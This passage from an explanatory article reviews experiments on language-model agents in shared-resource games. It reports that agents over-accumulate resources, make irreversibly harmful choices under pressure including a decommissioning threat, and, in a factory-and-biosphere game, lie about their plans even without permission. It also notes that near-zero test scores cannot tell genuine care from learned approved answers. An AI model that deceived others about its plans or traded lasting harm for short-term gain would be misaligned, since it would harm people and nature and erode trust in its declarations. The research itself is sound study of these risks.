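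Both models could usually keep a single quantity near a target but had much more trouble with two. Each quantity drifted down by an average of one unit per step, so the model only had to add about one unit to each per step. It earned a point for every unit it added. But if a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance, so it lost 110 points when a quantity was 11 units too high.

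The models often did the task correctly for tens of steps, then began to increase one quantity repeatedly. One model added a larger amount at each step. Sometimes a model also neglected the other quantity, and once this behaviour started, the model usually didn't recover.

In the last task, the models had to increase two totals while keeping them balanced, with each additional unit worth less than the one before. They frequently increased one total and ignored the other. An explicit hint to balance the two improved the results considerably, though some runs still failed after a good start.

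Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified these recurring failures by reading the logs, but did not measure how common they are. Some runs went well to the end. Both models are small and date from 2024.

The pattern resembles the AI system with a bounded goal that keeps building anyway, but the cause may be more mundane. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may continue the pattern in its own recent answers instead of responding to the situation. A model that added 3, 4 and 5 units would then add 6, even with no goal of accumulating more. Such a model could still ruin a fishery, but engineers could probably fix this fault more easily than a real goal of unlimited growth. They might, for example, give the model a short summary in place of the full record.

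### One sentence in the instructions

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the agents' goals, and small changes in wording had large effects. Rehm asked models to vote, under different conditions, on a law that expelled one named agent. When the lake was too small for everyone, agents voted for their own expulsion 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

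Votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. In another test, models approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the law would expel someone only in a later crisis. Most voters who saw the second version mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so they had generally understood the law.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested how well a model's concern for nature withstands pressure from its instructions. They wrote 22 decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another benefited everyone. The instructions ranged from neutral to a threat to decommission the model. Averaged over six levels of pressure, Qwen3-30B chose the harmful option about 25% of the time, and in the most extreme cases it did so 64% to 77% of the time.

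Further training on documents about outcomes that were good for people, nature and AI systems reduced the average to between 0.4% and 9%. Northen and Wang then told the models to talk warmly about sustainability but base their decisions on short-term business figures. Under these instructions, the original model chose the harmful option 97% of the time, compared with 7% for the most robust retrained version. The version with the most intensive training was the least robust of the three.

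Northen and Wang also tested 21 current models. The best almost never chose the harmful option, a much better result than the small models achieved in the resource games. But these scores are so close to zero that the test can no longer distinguish a model that cares deeply about nature from one that has only learned to give the approved answer. The test also presents decisions one at a time, so a good score does not show how several copies of the same model would share a forest for years.

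### A game in which industry can grow

GovSim makes conservation unusually attractive because its fish double every month. A sole owner of the lake would earn more by emptying it only if she valued a fish next month at less than half a fish today. Even a patient planner could choose to empty a lake if she could sell the fish and buy machines that multiply faster than the fish do, but agents can't do this in GovSim or make a similar trade in the energy and BioBlue tests.

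In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), AI agents play a game in which they build factories and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry would make the biosphere regrow, when it could only slow the depletion.

Agents that were told the current state of the biosphere depleted it less and lied less. Seeing their neighbours' resources made agents attack more often, yet more of the biosphere survived. Some agents misrepresented their plans even without permission to lie, which is a bad sign for agreements that depend on honest declarations.

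These results support the idea that better information encourages restraint, even among armed rivals. But every player in this game loses if the biosphere runs out, which might not be true of an automated industry.
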